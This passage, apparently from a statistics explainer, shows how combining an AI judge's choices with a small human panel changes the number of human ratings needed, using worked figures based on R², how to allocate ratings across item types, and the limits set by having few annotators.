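panel pairs. In the example, *R*² is about 0.34, which gives 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.66) ≈ 43. This is a little more than 38 because the formula assumes that researchers give the judge's choices the best possible weight instead of taking them at face value. Adding more pairs for the judge soon stops helping. With 30 panel pairs and this *R*², the design can never be worth more than 30 / (1 − 0.34), or about 45.

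A better judge saves many more human ratings. In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human ratings without a model needs only 65 when *R*² is 0.70 and there are 2,000 model ratings. But when *R*² is 0.10 and the study would otherwise need 100 human ratings, doubling the model ratings from 200 to 400 only lowers the human ratings needed from 95 to 92. A small pilot gives a poor estimate of *R*². For the 30 shared pairs above, the plausible range is roughly 0.1 to 0.6.

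Researchers can also send the panel more of the pairs that the judge handles badly. Kim considers 500 items of a type where *R*² is 0.8 and 500 where it is 0.3. The plan that needs the fewest human ratings has people rate 33 of the first type and 61 of the second. The reduction in ratings compared with an equal split is usually modest. It reaches 12.9% when the judge is very good on one type and very bad on the other, but is just over 2% when the difference is moderate.

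The corrected rate estimates how this panel would have voted on all 300 pairs, so it keeps any bias the three annotators share. Adding more judge choices is like adding more pairs, so it cannot make up for having few annotators.
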